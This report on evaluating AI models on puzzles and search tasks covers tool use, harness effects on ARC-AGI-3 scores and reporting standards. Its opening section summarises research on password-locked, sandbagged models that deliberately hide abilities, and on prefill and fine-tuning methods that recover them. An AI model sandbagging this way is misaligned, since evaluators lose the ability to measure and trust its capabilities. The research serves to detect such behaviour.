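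Abilities hidden by these locks may be easier to recover than abilities hidden for other reasons. In a small experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it later. The researchers made no special effort to get their models to resist clever prompts, so the study is a poor test of prompting.

A later study, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), uses two kinds of password-locked model, which are described in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). The first gives wrong answers unless the password is present. The second is also trained with circuit breaking, which makes its internal activity, as well as its output, differ when the password is missing. This is meant to make the ability harder to recover.

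The 2026 paper also uses prefill, in which the evaluator writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Prefill needs no examples or training, and it recovers part of the hidden ability. Prompting can therefore partly unlock some models, but the evaluator's score will still be too low.

Fine-tuning can also fail for ordinary reasons. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a model may do better with its own non-human strategy than by imitating human examples. On puzzles, a model trained to copy a person's careful search could easily lose a shortcut it had already learned.

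Fine-tuning also complicates measurement because it may teach the model a new ability rather than bring out one it already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for separating these two effects. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, the model fairly clearly had the ability already, because one example can't teach a model to program. Training with an interpreter raised a Qwen2.5 model's score from 44 to 72 percent, but the source of that gain is much less clear. Some of it may come from ability the model already had, and some the model probably learned.

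None of these experiments measures what a model gains from tools. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is serious for search problems because an interpreter often makes the largest difference there. Even after fine-tuning, a model may score far lower on a puzzle without an interpreter than it could with one.

### Whether to count the interpreter

The case for testing a model together with an interpreter is strongest when evaluators want to know what people could do with the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, lists a Python interpreter among its elicitation techniques, along with better prompts and choosing the best of several answers. Its purpose is to find out "what models can be used to achieve". It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold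 increase in training compute would. METR's guidelines likewise require at least a command line whose output the model can see. A person who wants to misuse a model will have a computer, so a test that forbids code would underestimate the risk.

Khan and colleagues want evaluators to run each model both without tools and with a standard set that includes an interpreter and a persistent scratchpad. They think the runs without tools mainly measure how brittle text is for carrying out long procedures.

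Shojaee and colleagues banned code to see whether the model itself could follow a procedure. ARC Prize keeps tool scores separate on ARC-AGI-3 because the people who set the benchmark's human baseline had no interpreter or scratchpad. ARC Prize therefore describes scores from the PRO-LONG harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

An interpreter can also include software that solves the problems by itself. The planner LAMA, for example, solved 204 of the 360 problems in Corrêa and colleagues' test without a language model. If a sandbox included LAMA, any model able to pass it the problem files could score about 204, well above the 157 that DeepSeek-R1 solved in text. That score would be a useful measure of the whole system but very weak evidence of the model's own ability. Running the tool alone, or with a much weaker model, would show how much the stronger model adds.

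Which score to use depends on the question. Someone assessing a deployed system's risk or usefulness needs its score with the best tools its users are likely to have. For Opus 5 on large logic puzzles, that is closer to 55.7 percent than to 15.6 percent. Someone studying the network itself, for instance how many states it can track, has to forbid code and, for some questions, written reasoning too. The 55.7 percent score would badly mislead that researcher. Much of the dispute over Apple's experiments comes from this difference in purpose.

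### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A harness can change a score greatly even when the comparison doesn't involve code. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in its Standard harness and 99.9 percent in its Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

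The two headline figures also differ in reasoning effort, since the first comes from the "max" setting and the second from "high". ARC Prize's full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

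At equal effort, the gap between the two harnesses ranges from 36 to 80 points. Effort affects scores a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the other. At max effort, the runs in the higher-scoring harness also cost less, about $17,300 against $26,100. The gap doesn't measure how much Astra gains from running code, because the harnesses differ in how they manage context.

OpenAI had described a likely mechanism two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it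 used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on these games.

OpenAI has an interest in settings that favour its models, and it reports only the combined effect of the two changes. But ARC Prize later ran Astra both ways itself and also found a large gain. It still reports the Standard score because that setting gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with one. The Provider Adapter score of 99.9 percent shows how well Astra plays with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, and is the better lower bound on what Astra can do. For comparing Astra with other companies' models, the Standard score of 62.7 percent is more suitable.

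Many people nevertheless compared scores across the two harnesses. The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the comparison that spread was between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8 percent.

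### What to state in a test report

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from a Canadian government department, asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact system, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. Search problems call for some further details, most of which have already caused confusion in published results:

| Subject | What to state | A case where it mattered |
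| --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | Rules, sizes, shortest solutions, and proof that each puzzle can be solved | Some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution |
| Model | Version, provider and reasoning effort | Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 percent in one harness |
| Prompt | The full text, and whether it forbids, allows or requires code | GPT-4o went from 18 to 63 percent |
| Tools | Libraries, time limits, and whether the model sees the output and can try again | Models in Tong and colleagues' test never saw their programs fail |
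| Memory | What the model keeps from one turn to the next | Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores |
| Budget | Token limit, number of attempts, and how the evaluator combines them | GPT-4 solved 5 percent of Game of 24 puzzles with one answer and 28 percent with 15 attempts and a validator |
| Scoring | Whether plans must be shortest, and what happens to unreadable or unfinished answers | Most of Opus 4.6's answers with executed code were missing from Tong and colleagues' results |
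| Method used | How often code ran, and whether the programs searched | GPT-OSS printed answers from its trace |

Evaluators should also describe the prompts and settings they tried and dropped, so that readers can judge how hard they looked for a better score. METR suggests a demanding final check, in which the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one.

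Confidence intervals can be too narrow when a model uses the same program for several puzzles. ISED gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89 percent for a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The same calculation gives 25 to 58 percent for Qwen 3, which succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts at Block World with executed programs. But those attempts probably came from only five programs, each tried at six sizes. Two working programs out of five give an interval of 12 to 77 percent. Evaluators should state how many separate programs the model wrote, as well as how many puzzles those programs solved.
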